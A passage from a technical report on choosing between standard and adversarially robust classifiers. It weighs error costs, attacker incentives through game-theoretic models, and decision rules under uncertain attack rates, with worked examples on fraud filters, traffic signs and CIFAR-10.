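Burton warns that nobody can fully describe the inputs a self-driving car will meet, so exposure weights for driving are approximate. He also counts a wrong output as a safety failure only if later processing steps don't compensate for it. A carmaker should therefore sort new errors by what the car would have done, rather than by the classifier's output.

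New errors may also be more common in some classes than in others, so they should be counted separately for each class. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) does this for adversarially trained networks.

A company replacing one robust model with another should repeat the comparison on attacked inputs. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that the new model still classifies correctly when unaltered, but misclassifies under attacks that the old model resisted.

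Many errors have no recorded cost. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, propose estimating it from the votes of the people who labelled the data. If ten people agree that a comment is toxic, an error on it counts about seven times as much as an error on a comment that split them six to four. One classifier of toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3% but a cost-weighted error rate of only 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments that people disagreed about. On photographs of wild and cultivated plants, where an AI model rated how clear each case was, the two rates were much closer (11.7% and 10.4%).

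This method measures how ambiguous an input is, which may have little to do with the harm an error would cause. A stop sign half covered in snow would get a low weight, although misreading it could kill someone. The weights make more sense for content moderation, where reasonable people might decide a borderline case either way.

### Protecting only the harmful confusions

Adversarial training normally tries to prevent every wrong output. A company that cares about only some of them can write a *cost matrix*, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each output, where each cell gives the cost of giving that output for that class. For a filter that only allows or bans items, the matrix for attacks has one cell above zero, for banned items that the filter allows.

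*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) builds such a matrix into training. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty for each confusion an attacker might cause, weighted by its cost, so a confusion with zero cost adds no penalty. The networks were small enough to *certify*, which means proving that no change within the budget can cause a given confusion. The paper's robust error rate is the share of images without such a proof, so the true rate is no higher.

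One network was trained on handwritten digits to resist all 90 possible confusions. For 10.08% of the fours, there was no proof that an attacker couldn't turn them into nines. Training against that one confusion cut the unproven share to 1.02% and also lowered the natural error rate from 3.39% to 3.00%. The gain was smaller when more confusions mattered. With the 45 confusions that start from an odd digit, the unproven share fell from 14.45% to 9.97%.

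They also imagined a cheque forger who profits by changing small digits into larger ones, with a cost equal to the square of the difference, so turning a 1 into a 9 costs 64 and turning it into a 2 costs 1. Cost-sensitive training reduced the average cost from 2.245 to 0.947, while the natural error rate rose slightly, from 3.39% to 3.47%.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255, training against the confusion of frogs with birds lowered the unproven share from 19.90% to 1.20% and the natural error rate from 31.80% to 27.88%. That natural error rate is still far higher than that of the unprotected networks in earlier sections, probably because these networks are small and their robustness has to be proven.

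Xin and colleagues extended the idea to larger networks with *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes the most common label. For one harmful confusion on CIFAR-10, their method was 80.9% accurate and certified 93.5% of the relevant images, compared with 61.2% and 92.4% for Zhang and Evans' method. On the skin lesions, it certified 34.4% of the relevant images, while the best method that ignores costs certified 21.1%. But the same network detected only 41.3% of malignant lesions with no attacker involved.

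Defending everything can also weaken the defence against the attacks that attackers prefer. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) reports that adversarial training protects classes the attacker doesn't want to reach, and so lets more attacks reach the classes he does. Kireev and colleagues similarly found that, on tabular data, defences that treated every example as equally important could be less robust against attackers who preferred the valuable ones.

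The main difficulty is choosing the costs in the matrix. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) uses values that seem plausible and notes that real costs may be hard to quantify. The worst mistake is to assign zero cost to a harmful confusion, because that leaves it undefended. If the company isn't sure that a confusion is harmless, a small positive cost is safer.

Weighting errors by their consequences during training doesn't always reduce errors overall. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), which involves no attackers, raised the share of severe failures caught from 85.1% to 98.5%, but false alarms rose from 14.3% to 33.3%. Kang and Mussmann tried several ways of training with their weights and found inconsistent benefits. Even if training with costs doesn't help, a company can still use them to choose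 between finished models.

### Injury, money and privacy on one scale

Safety engineers and security engineers rate harm differently. Under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). They separately rate how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver can prevent the harm. Under the security standard ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts, each from "negligible" to "severe". A leaked photograph of a driver's face may be a severe privacy impact under ISO/SAE 21434, but the ISO 26262 severity scale covers only injuries.

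Neither scale gives a value for k, because the ratings are ranks, not amounts. An S3 injury is worse than an S1 injury, but the scale doesn't define how many S1 injuries would be equally bad. Nor does a shared rating of "severe" make a financial loss and an injury equally bad.

If both kinds of error cause the same type of harm, the company can compare them without a common scale. The carmaker's vehicles in the previous section read 100 million signs a day and pass about 1,000 stickered ones a year. The robust classifier would add about 1.1 billion natural errors a year and remove 500 adversarial ones. If one in ten million of the added errors injures someone, they would cause 110 injuries a year. The robust classifier would then reduce injuries only if more than 22% of the 500 adversarial errors would have caused one. The carmaker could estimate both injury rates from simulations and road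 tests.

When the two kinds of error cause different kinds of harm, it helps to work out the exchange rate between them at which the decision would change. If a robust model prevents one serious injury a year and its extra natural errors cost $4 million a year, the company only has to decide whether preventing a serious injury is worth $4 million. It can compare its answer with the money values governments put on prevented deaths and injuries when they plan roads.

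Privacy harms are harder to convert to money, because a fine or settlement shows what a leak costs the company, which may be far more or far less than the harm to the person. Some people also reject putting a monetary value on injuries, and a company may set limits on harm that apply whatever the expected cost. For other harms, it is more honest to state a range for each conversion and check whether the choice of classifier changes within that range.

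### Who bears the cost

The marketplace's table above includes only its own losses. If an adversarial error costs it $600, the robust model saves it $306,000 a day on attacks but adds $259,740 a day in natural errors, for a net gain of $46,260. However, 1,300 of the 1,450 new errors in the test cost the marketplace nothing because nobody complained, though the sellers may still have lost time or sales. If each added error costs sellers $3 on average, they lose $389,610 a day while the marketplace gains $46,260.

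Counting only its own costs can also bias the marketplace toward the standard model. Suppose a banned item that gets through costs the marketplace $100 in refunds and does $2,000 of harm to the buyer, who may have bought counterfeit medicine. Using only its own costs, the marketplace calculates k as 50 and keeps the standard model. When everyone's costs are included, k is $2,100 / $5, or 420, and the robust model is the better choice.

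Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate the harm to road users, so a carmaker that follows it has to consider more than its own recall costs. Other companies can do something similar by calculating k twice, once with their own costs and once with everybody's. If the two values fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, somebody outside the company is worse off because of its choice, and the company should record who.

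The errors may also fall mostly on a few people. A seller whose goods photograph badly might get an error on every listing, and the tenth will frustrate her more than the first. The marketplace can check for this by recording the account number with each result when it compares the two models.

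## What changes if attackers respond to the choice?

The cost formula uses the same attack rate for every model it compares, but attackers can notice that a filter has become easier or harder to fool. Suppose a bank uses the robust filter from the running example, with a natural error rate of 18% and an adversarial error rate of 49%, and finds that attackers alter 0.5% of its payments. If a natural error costs $1 and k is 10, the break-even attack rate is 2.5%, so the bank switches to the standard filter and expects errors to cost about 10 cents per payment instead of 20. But the standard filter lets every altered payment through. If fraudsters find out and the attack rate rises to 3%, errors will cost 35 cents per payment.

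A bank that measures the attack rate while using the standard filter can wrongly reject the robust one. If the rate is 2% with either filter, errors cost about 25 cents per payment with the standard filter and 27 cents with the robust one. But if the robust filter would halve the number of attempted attacks, its errors would cost 23 cents per payment.

The formula still works if each model has its own attack rate. But the rate is difficult to predict for a model the bank has never used, because the prediction requires some theory of how attackers decide whether to attack.

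### The attacker's decision and the defender's

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, by Maximilian Samsinger and colleagues, treats the decision as a game between a defender, who classifies inputs, and an attacker, who controls a share of them, r_max. In the version the paper analyses fully, the defender chooses between a standard and a robust model, and the attacker chooses between one known attack and leaving the inputs alone. Both choose at the same time, and either can randomise. For example, the defender might use the robust model for 70% of inputs.

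| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | Studying the target, training a copy of its model | Collecting data, training the model |
| Cost per input | Computing the change, paying for queries | Running the model |
| Good outcome | Gain when the model gets an altered input wrong | Reward for a correct output |
| Bad outcome | Loss when the attack fails | Penalty for a wrong output |

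The paper assumes that initial costs are the same whatever each side chooses, so they don't affect the decision. An attack pays on average if its success rate is above a threshold:

threshold success rate = (cost per attempt + loss from a failure) / (gain from a success + loss from a failure)

An attacker's success rate is the model's adversarial error rate. Suppose a fraudster spends $10 preparing each altered payment, gains $100 if it passes, and loses a stolen card worth $20 if it doesn't. His threshold, the success rate at which he breaks even, is 30/120, or 25%. He will attack both filters, since even the robust one lets 49% of altered payments through. Samsinger and colleagues expect real thresholds to be close to zero, because attempts cost little and the law rarely punishes failed ones. An attacker with such a threshold alters every input he can reach.

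The defender wants the highest *correct classification rate*, the share of all inputs that the model gets right at attack rate p:

correct classification rate = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy

This assumes that both models cost the same to run, which is usually true when only their training differs. But randomized smoothing runs the network many times per input. If that added 10 cents per input, and a right answer were worth $1 more than a wrong one, the break-even attack rate in the running example would rise from 20% to 36% for k = 1.

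### Checking the 17% figure

The attack rate at which the two models have the same correct classification rate is the *crossover*. It is the break-even attack rate for k = 1. Samsinger and colleagues calculated it for the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, and concluded that the undefended network is better if attackers alter less than about 17% of inputs. The original results give a lower figure:

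| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, adversarially trained | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 87.3% | |
| 7 steps | 4.1% | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| 20 steps | 3.5% | 45.8% | 15.7% |
| 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 0.0% | 64.2% | 11.0% |

For the 20-step attack, clean accuracy differs by 7.9 points and robust accuracy by 42.3 points, so the crossover is 7.9 / (7.9 + 42.3), or 15.7%. Neither direct attack gives 17%. The paper shows the crossover on a graph, so 17% may be a rough reading of where the two lines meet. The difference doesn't affect the paper's argument, but a company that expects 16% of its inputs to be attacks would choose the wrong network if it relied on 17%.

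The last row describes an attacker who can't see the network's weights, so he trains his own copy in the same way and designs his attacks against that. These attacks still fool the undefended network every time, but they fool the adversarially trained one much less often than direct attacks do, so the crossover falls to 11%. In an earlier example in this report, the crossover rose because poorly informed attackers were assumed to mostly fail against the standard model. Which case applies depends on how good a copy the attacker can make.

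### Why the attack rate can settle at the crossover

A more cautious fraudster spends $40 on each attempt and loses another $50 if it fails. If a successful attempt gains him $100, he breaks even at a success rate of 90/150, or 60%, which makes the standard filter worth attacking but not the robust one. Suppose he can reach 30% of the bank's payments and k is 1, so the crossover is 20%.

If the bank always uses the standard filter, the attacker alters all 30%, and the bank would do better with the robust filter. If it always uses the robust filter, the attacker stops, and the bank would do better with the standard one. So no pair of fixed choices is stable.

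The game has one *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The bank uses the standard filter for 22% of payments, chosen at random. On average, 60% of attacks then succeed, so the fraudster gains nothing by attacking more or less often. He alters 20% of all payments, which is about two-thirds of those he can reach. The bank then gets the same share of payments right with either filter, so it has no reason to change how often it uses each one.

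In this equilibrium, the attack rate depends only on the two filters' error rates, because it must make the bank indifferent between them. If harsher penalties raised the fraudster's threshold to 80%, he would still alter 20% of payments. The bank would benefit, because it could use the standard filter for 61% of payments instead of 22%.

The mixture disappears if the fraudster can reach less than 20% of payments, because the attack rate then can't exceed the crossover and the standard filter is always the bank's best reply. The paper's main advice is therefore not to defend the classifier if r_max is at or below the crossover. Samsinger and colleagues think r_max could realistically be as low as 1%, and note that neither side knows it in practice.

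They also doubt that real attackers and defenders would ever reach the mixed equilibrium. A small change by one side makes the other switch completely to one option, so the balance would not last. The result's conditions are more useful than a forecast that attack rates will settle at 20%.

### The equilibrium with a cost ratio of 10

The paper assumes that an adversarial error costs the defender the same as a natural error, and lists this among the assumptions others might dispute. If an adversarial error instead costs ten times as much (k = 10), the equilibrium attack rate falls from 20% to 2.5%, the break-even rate at which the bank is indifferent between the filters. The bank still uses the standard filter for 22% of payments, because that share depends on the fraudster's payoffs, not the bank's. The advice to skip the robust filter now applies only if attackers can reach at most 2.5%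 of payments.

The game also assumes that the attacker has only one attack. An attacker with several will choose the most profitable, which may not be the one that succeeds most often. Suppose a careful alteration costs $60 and succeeds 49% of the time, while a crude one costs $1 and succeeds 30% of the time. If a successful attack brings in $100, the careful attack loses $11 per attempt on average and the crude one earns $29. A bank that tests only the careful attack will wrongly conclude that it has deterred the attacker.

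The defender may also have more than two models to choose from. The paper compares an undefended CIFAR-10 network with four robust ones from earlier work. The undefended network is best when the attack rate is below about 10%, one robust network is best between about 10% and 30%, and another is best above about 30%. The other two are not best at any attack rate.

### If the defender moves first

The bank keeps its filter in place for months, and the fraudster can probe it before deciding what to do, so the two don't really choose at the same time. Game theorists call this a *leader-follower* or Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a choice and the follower observes it and responds.

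Moving first can help the bank a lot. Suppose k is 10, the cautious fraudster can reach 3% of payments, and a natural error costs $1.

| The bank's choice | Attack rate | Cost of errors per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter for every payment | 3% | 35 cents |
| Mixture, if both sides choose at the same time | 2.5% | 30 cents |
| Robust filter for every payment | 0% | 18 cents |
| Standard filter for just under 22% of payments | 0% | 15 cents |

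The robust filter deters the attacker because only 49% of his attempts would succeed, and he needs 60%. In the simultaneous game the bank can't use this threat, because once he stops attacking, it would prefer to switch back to the standard filter. The last row has the lowest cost, but it is fragile because if the bank picks a filter at random each time, he can resubmit a payment until it reaches the standard one.

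Deterrence also changes the advice about attackers who can reach few inputs. If the robust filter deters the fraudster, it removes all adversarial errors, rather than just the 51% of attacks it would otherwise stop. It is then cheaper than the standard filter if he can reach more than 1.3% of payments, instead of 2.5%, so the paper's rule is too strict for a bank that can commit to a deterrent. Moving first makes no difference to the rule for the first fraudster, whose threshold is 25%, because he would attack either filter.

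Adversarial training is itself a leader-follower problem, in which the attacker sees the model and then alters every input at no cost. Other versions give the attacker costs. Ríos Insua and colleagues' review, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes one that Brückner and Scheffer proposed in 2011, in which the defender chooses a model while predicting how an attacker with known costs will alter the data. This requires solving the attacker's problem inside the defender's, which is so hard that Brückner and Scheffer restricted it to simple classes of model.

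Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a different investment. Their defender pays to find flaws in an AI system before attackers do, and to repair it faster after a break-in. The attacker observes both rates and decides how much effort to spend searching for a flaw. He gives up if the product of the two rates reaches this level:

finding rate × repair rate ≥ (value of access per unit of time × flaws found per unit of effort) / cost per unit of effort

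A defender may be able to deter an attacker but do better overall by spending less. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the defender loses 4 units per opportunity for attack if it invests nothing more. Deterring the attacker takes an investment of about 3.4 units. The defender's best choice brings the total to about 3.0 units, including the remaining losses, and leaves a one-in-three chance of a break-in. They chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from real attacks.

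Their model also predicts that a better defence can at first make an attacker try harder, because he has to compete with the defender's faster search for flaws. The chance of a break-in still falls, so a rise in attempts after an upgrade doesn't prove that the upgrade failed. Because the model leaves out natural errors, a designer can't use it to choose between two classifiers.

### Attackers who check before they act

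Kireev and colleagues model an attacker who acts only if his gain exceeds his cost by some margin, and who can query the classifier before he commits himself. He decides about each input separately and never pays for a failed attack, so a low average success rate deters him less. Suppose the cautious fraudster prepares 1,000 altered payments and can check them in advance at little cost. He sends all 1,000 if the bank uses the standard filter, but only the 490 that he knows will pass if it uses the robust one. With the robust filter, the bank sees the attack rate fall by about half, but every remaining attack succeeds. If it multiplied this lower rate by the tested adversarial error rate of 49%, it would count the filter's protection twice and expect about 240 losses instead of 490.

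The model also suggests using a larger training budget for more valuable inputs, because a rational attacker will spend no more on altering an input than its gain minus the profit he requires. Kireev and colleagues tested this on about 600,000 payments, assuming that fraudsters could change the card type, the email domain and the device. With no defence, attacks on one neural network earned an average of $125 each. After the network was trained against attackers who required a given profit, attackers could succeed only if they accepted less.

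Defences that treat every input as equally important can do worse against attackers who prefer the valuable ones. On a set of home loan applications, a profit-seeking attacker earned more against one such model than against an undefended one. Training with the profit-based limits made both this attacker and one with a fixed budget less successful, so the paper recommends it when the defender doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

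Another option is to ignore every feature that the attacker can change. Then no manipulation in the threat model can succeed. On a set of Twitter accounts, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the payments, and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the loan applications, where guessing would give about 50%. The bank should include such a model among its candidates, since it may beat an adversarially trained one.

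### If the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs

All these games require the defender to know what the attacker gains and loses. Game theorists call payoffs *common knowledge* when each side knows the other's payoffs and knows that the other knows them. Ríos Insua and colleagues doubt that this holds in security, because attackers hide such information. They propose *adversarial risk analysis*, in which the defender describes its uncertainty about the attacker with probability distributions and uses them to derive the probability of an attack.

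Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, work this out for a filter that separates malicious inputs from innocent ones. They assume that the attacker alters only the malicious ones. The defender takes these steps:

1. Choose probability distributions for the attacker's gain from a success, his loss from a failure and his cost for each kind of change.
2. Choose another distribution for how likely he thinks it is that the filter will catch each altered input. The filter's own estimate is a sensible centre for it.
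3. Draw one value from each distribution, which gives one possible attacker, and work out his most profitable action.
4. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which an action comes out best is the estimated probability that the attacker takes it.

Naveiro and colleagues then use these probabilities to reclassify each input the filter receives, based on which original inputs an attacker might have changed into it and how likely he was to do so. The same steps can produce an attack rate for each of the bank's filters. Suppose attackers can reach 3% of payments and k is 10. In 50% of the draws, the attacker's threshold is so low that he would attack whichever filter the bank used. In 30% he would attack only the standard filter, and in 20% he would attack neither. The expected attack rate is then 80% of 3%, or 2.4%, for the standard filter and 50% of 3%, or 1.5%, for the robust one.

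The standard filter's errors then cost 28.9 cents per payment and the robust filter's cost 25.1 cents, so the robust one is better. If the rate were fixed at 2.4% for both, the robust filter would cost 29.3 cents and the bank would keep the standard one. The bank doesn't need precise distributions in this case, because 2.4% is so close to the break-even rate that the robust filter is cheaper if it deters more than about 3% of the simulated attackers.

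Step 2 is a weakness of the method because what the attacker expects from the filter depends on what he thinks the defender expects from him, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a neutral distribution there. The simulated attackers also always choose their most profitable action, while real ones may copy a method they read about or attack for reasons that have little to do with profit.

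### When a robust model can deter attackers

A robust model deters an attacker only if its adversarial error rate is below the attacker's threshold, and these error rates are still high. In the CIFAR-10 comparison from *SORA* (2026), attacks at 8/255 succeed more than half the time against even the most robust of the five networks described earlier. The best network in the 2024 scaling study failed on about 26% of attacked images, though some of those images no longer matched their labels. The table shows what it would take to deter an attacker who gains $100 from each success.

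| Share of attacks that succeed | Cost per attempt that deters him, if failure costs nothing extra | Loss per failure that deters him, if attempts are free |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | No loss is enough |
| 49% | $49 | $96 |
| 26% | $26 | $35 |
| 5% | $5 | $5.26 |

Altering a photograph or a payment usually costs far less than $26, so a more robust model alone will rarely deter attackers of online filters, though it will still stop some of their attacks. When attackers are not deterred, the fixed-rate formula is a fair guide, with r_max as the attack rate.

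Deterrence is more plausible when a failed attempt has serious consequences. Someone who tries to fool a face recognition gate at a border has to be there in person, and guards may arrest him if he fails. An online marketplace could create a smaller penalty by requiring sellers to pay a deposit and keeping it when the classifier flags a banned item. But honest sellers would also lose deposits through natural errors, which the robust model makes more often.

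High set-up costs can deter small attackers as well. Samsinger and colleagues assume that the attacker pays his initial costs even if he doesn't attack, but he may be able to stop before spending the money. Suppose the first fraudster, whose threshold is 25%, needs $50,000 to develop his method. Against the standard filter he earns $90 per altered payment and needs 556 payments to recover the money. Against the robust filter he earns $28.80 and needs 1,737. If he can make only 1,000 payments, the robust filter deters him, although each attempt would still be profitable before set-up costs.

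An attacker's limited knowledge also helps the defender. The attacker who worked from a copy fooled the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues 36% of the time, compared with 54% for a direct attack with 20 steps. An attacker whose threshold is 45% would be deterred only if he had to work from a copy and knew that his chances were poor. If a bank installs a robust filter without telling anyone, the filter won't deter fraudsters until they have lost some money trying to get past it.

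An attacker who gives up on one method may switch to another. Most of the real attackers described earlier used deletion, recolouring or impersonation, which a filter trained against tiny changes does little to discourage. Others will move to a bank with a weaker filter. The first bank still saves money, but its customers may also have accounts at the second, and total fraud may hardly change.

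## How should one choose when the attack rate is uncertain?

In the running example, the robust model is the cheaper one if attackers alter more than 2.5% of inputs and the cost ratio k is 10. Suppose a company's audits and records tell it only that the attack rate lies somewhere between 0.1% and 5%. If a natural error costs $1, the two models' errors cost this much per input:

| Attack rate | Standard model | Robust model | Cheaper model |
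|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.0 cents | 18.5 cents | Standard, by 12.5 cents |
| 1% | 15.0 cents | 22.7 cents | Standard, by 7.8 cents |
| 2.5% | 29.9 cents | 29.8 cents | About equal |
| 4% | 44.8 cents | 36.9 cents | Robust, by 7.9 cents |
| 5% | 54.8 cents | 41.6 cents | Robust, by 13.2 cents |

The company has to choose without knowing which row it is in. It can use any of several rules, and they lead to different models.

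### Expected cost under a stated distribution

The company can write down how likely it thinks each attack rate is and choose the model with the lowest average cost. Both models' costs rise linearly with the attack rate, so only the mean attack rate matters. The robust model is cheaper on average if that mean is above 2.5%.

If every attack rate between 0.1% and 5% is equally likely, the mean is 2.55%, and the robust model costs 30.0 cents per input, compared with 30.4 cents for the standard one. But someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude might think that each doubling is equally likely, so that the rate is as likely to be between 0.1% and 0.2% as between 2% and 4%. The mean is then (5% − 0.1%) / ln 50, or 1.25%, and the standard model costs 17.5 cents and the robust one 23.9 cents.

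This rule uses everything the company believes about the attack rate, and a company that makes millions of predictions cares mostly about the average. But the company may have no good reason to prefer one distribution to the other. Small chances of high rates also affect the mean a lot. If the company keeps the second distribution but adds a 7% chance that the rate is 20%, the mean rises to about 2.6% and the robust model becomes the better choice.

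### Minimax cost

Under the *minimax cost* rule, the company picks the model with the lower worst-case cost. Both models cost the most at an attack rate of 5%, where the standard model costs 54.8 cents and the robust one 41.6 cents, so the company chooses the robust model.

To apply this rule, the company needs to know only the top of the range, and it can tell its finance department the most that errors will cost. The rule also makes sense if attackers are likely to notice a weak model and alter every input they can reach, because the top of the range is then the rate to expect. Otherwise, the rule can be very wasteful. The company would choose the robust model whenever it couldn't rule out a rate above 2.5%, even if it were almost certain that the rate was 0.1% and that the robust model would triple its costs.

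### Minimax regret

*Regret* is how much more a model costs than the one that would have been cheapest at the true attack rate. Under minimax regret, the company picks the model whose largest possible regret is smallest. The standard model's largest regret is 13.2 cents, at an attack rate of 5%, and the robust model's is 12.5 cents, at 0.1%. The company should therefore choose the robust model, though the difference is only 0.7 cents.

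With two models, this rule picks the robust one if the midpoint of the range is above the break-even rate. The midpoint here is 2.55%, and the break-even rate is 2.49% before rounding. If the company had put the top of its range at 4.8%, the midpoint would be 2.45% and the rule would pick the standard model. Nobody can estimate the top of such a range to within 0.2 percentage points, so the rule gives no real guidance here.

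Minimax regret appeals to people who don't want to state any probabilities, and it accounts for both kinds of mistake. But choosing the ends of the range of attack rates has much the same effect as stating a distribution. When there are only two models to choose between, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating every rate in the range as equally likely.

Under minimax regret, adding a third model can also change the company's choice between the first two. Suppose the attack rate is between 0.1% and 4.8%, so the rule leads to the standard model. A supplier then offers a third model with a natural error rate of 29% and an adversarial error rate of 25%. At an attack rate of 4.8%, this model is about one cent cheaper than the robust one. The standard model's largest regret therefore rises from 12.1 to 13.2 cents, while the robust model's stays at 12.5. The third model's is 23.2,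 so the rule now leads to the robust model.

When two models nearly tie, it is better to look for a model between them. Among the CIFAR-10 networks in the *SORA* comparison, ATAS has a maximum regret of 5.3 cents for attack rates from 0.1% to 5%, with k = 10. The maximum is 13.2 cents for the unprotected network and 8.7 cents for the next most robust network, so moving the ends of the range slightly would not change the choice.

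### Fixed floors on both accuracies

Many organisations prefer to set minimum standards. If a company requires, for example, 90% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, neither model in the running example qualifies. If it lowers the clean accuracy minimum to 80%, only the robust model qualifies, whatever the attack rate.

Rehman and Shafique (2026) used floors in *ORBITAL* to choose a network that reads brain signals on a small device. They shrank the network by different amounts and chose the smallest version whose clean accuracy was at most 3 points below the full-size network's and whose robust accuracy was at most 2 points below. That version had 13% fewer parameters than the full-size network, 55.3% clean accuracy (compared with 57.4%) and 22.2% robust accuracy (compared with 21.3%).

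Another version had 26% fewer parameters and slightly higher robust accuracy, at 23.1%. Its clean accuracy was 53.95%, 3.44 points below the full-size network's. On these figures, raising the tolerance by half a point, to 3.5 points, would have made this version eligible, and the rule would have preferred it because it was shrunk twice as much as the network chosen. Rehman and Shafique fixed the tolerances in advance but didn't derive them from an attack rate or the cost of errors.

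A supplier can check a floor without knowing the buyer's attack rate, and a contract or a regulator may impose one. Floors also suit harms that the company won't trade against money. But a floor that the company chooses for itself implies a judgement about p and k, since accepting 13 points of natural error to avoid 51 points of adversarial error only makes sense if the weighted attack odds are above 0.255. The company should reserve floors for limits that it would keep at any attack rate, and choose the model with the lowest expected cost among those that pass.

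### How far a choice holds

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing the inputs to a calculation to see when the answer changes. The simplest version here is a graph of expected cost against attack rate, with a straight line for each model. The standard model's line starts at 5 cents and rises by almost 10 cents for each percentage point of attack rate, while the robust model's starts at 18 cents and rises by about 4.7. The lines cross at an attack rate of 2.5%. The company can then state its choice along with the range in which it holds, for example, "We use the standard model, which is cheaper as long as attackers alter less than 2.5% of inputs."

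That statement assumes that k is exactly 10. If k were 5, the lines would cross at 4.9%, and if it were 20, at 1.3%. So a company that believes k is between 5 and 20 can be confident in the standard model if the attack rate is below 1.3% and in the robust one if it is above 4.9%. Between those rates, the answer depends on k. The company should vary k and the attack rate together, because raising both can change the answer even when raising either one alone would not.

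Aljumaily and colleagues did this on a larger scale in their 2026 study of simulated oil wells. Their software weighs the probable causes of an odd reading and picks the response with the lowest expected cost, such as sending a repair crew, alerting the security team or asking an analyst to look. They recalculated the cost of each policy in 144 settings, combining different values of four inputs:

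- the cost of missing an attack, from 20 to 600 units
- the cost of a false alert to the security team, from 2 to 20 units
- the share of attacks that an analyst resolves, from half to all
- the share of cases that are attacks, from 0.5% to 10%

In every setting, one of the three proposed policies had the lowest cost, but which one varied. Waiting six hours before deciding was best in 113 settings, asking an analyst as soon as the alarm sounded in 21, and acting immediately on the estimated probabilities in 10. The margin was sometimes small. In one setting where a false alert cost only 2 units, the best policy cost 0.61 units per case, compared with 0.65 for alerting the security team every time.

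The analysis also assigned no cost to waiting six hours, although an attack can do damage in the meantime. Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that deciding at once would be better if an attack in progress did more than about 0.23 to 0.50 units of damage per hour, which is under 1% of the cost of a missed attack. The option that won most often across the 144 settings therefore depends on an hourly damage rate that none of the settings varied. The researchers made up the costs themselves, and they note that they didn't vary the structure of the cost table.

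Sensitivity analysis can also show how much it is worth paying to learn the attack rate. If the company knew the true rate before choosing, it would never pick the wrong model. If every rate from 0.1% to 5% is equally likely, knowing the true rate would save an average of 3.0 cents per input. If each doubling of the rate within that range is equally likely, it would save 1.0 cent. Over a million inputs, that is $10,000 to $30,000, which would easily cover the cost of the audit of about 120 random inputs described earlier.

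### A setting that can change later

A company can postpone part of the decision by using the adjustable network of Wang and colleagues, which takes λ as an input. They trained it with a method they call once-for-all adversarial training. For each image, they drew λ at random from six values between 0 and 1, then used it both as an input to the network and in the loss. Small added layers use λ to rescale the network's internal signals, so one network learns to behave differently at each setting.

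The first version worked poorly on a set of photographs of house numbers, with robust accuracy of about 62% and clean accuracy below 94% at every λ from 0.1 to 1. The network's internal signals at λ = 0 are very different from those at other values, so Wang and colleagues gave it two sets of normalisation statistics (which keep the signals on a standard scale), one for λ = 0 and one for the rest. The network could then move between 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy and 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy, against a seven-step attack at 8/255. It also worked at values of λ not used in training.

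With k = 10, the robust end of this network's range is cheaper than the accurate end when the attack rate is above about 1.1%. If the company always used the robust end, it would lose at most 2.4 cents per input compared with the best setting, at an attack rate of 0.1%. If it always used the accurate end, it could lose 9.9 cents, at a rate of 5%. Being able to switch is therefore worth at most 2.4 cents per input on this dataset. It is worth more when robustness reduces clean accuracy more.

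The method is also sensitive to the λ values used in training. Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, retrained it with different sets of values and found that clean accuracy varied by up to 11 points and robust accuracy by up to 22. Their alternative trains only at the two extremes of λ. It adds noise to the network's weights when the image has been attacked, and the user can adjust the noise after training to get settings in between. Kundu and colleagues report that training is up to 1.43 times faster and that both accuracies are often higher.

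An adjustable model helps only if the company changes the setting in time. Suppose attackers alter 5% of inputs on one day in twenty and 0.1% on the others. In the running example, the standard model costs 8.4 cents per input on average. If the company switches to the robust model on exactly the right days, it pays 7.8 cents. If it always switches one day late, it uses the standard model during each attack and the robust model on the quiet day afterwards, and pays 9.1 cents, more than if it had never switched. Many campaigns last less than a day, so a company should decide who may change the setting, and on what signal, before it counts on the savings.

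### Mixing two models

A company can also run a standard and a robust model on every input and combine their answers, so it doesn't have to know whether an attack is under way. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fact that robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Standard networks lack this property and are often extremely confident in wrong answers under attack.

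The combined probability of each class is:

(1 − α) × standard network's probability + α × robust network's probability

The standard network's answer always counts as 100% confident. Suppose α is 0.6 and the standard network answers "cat". If the robust network gives "dog" 85% and "cat" 10%, "dog" wins by 0.51 to 0.46. If the robust network is less sure and gives "dog" 50% and "cat" 40%, "cat" wins by 0.64 to 0.30. The standard network's answer therefore wins when the robust network is unsure, which on ordinary images often means that the robust network is wrong. In an attack, the robust network's answer wins if its lead over every other class is at least (1 − α)/α, or about 67 percentage points in this example.

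Bai and colleagues improve on simple mixing by first adjusting the robust network's scores, making its confident answers more confident and its hesitant ones less confident. The adjustment has three parameters. Choosing them requires one strong attack on a sample of images (about an hour for 1,000 CIFAR-100 images on one graphics card) and a search that takes seconds, but no training. The company can repeat the search to get a different balance.

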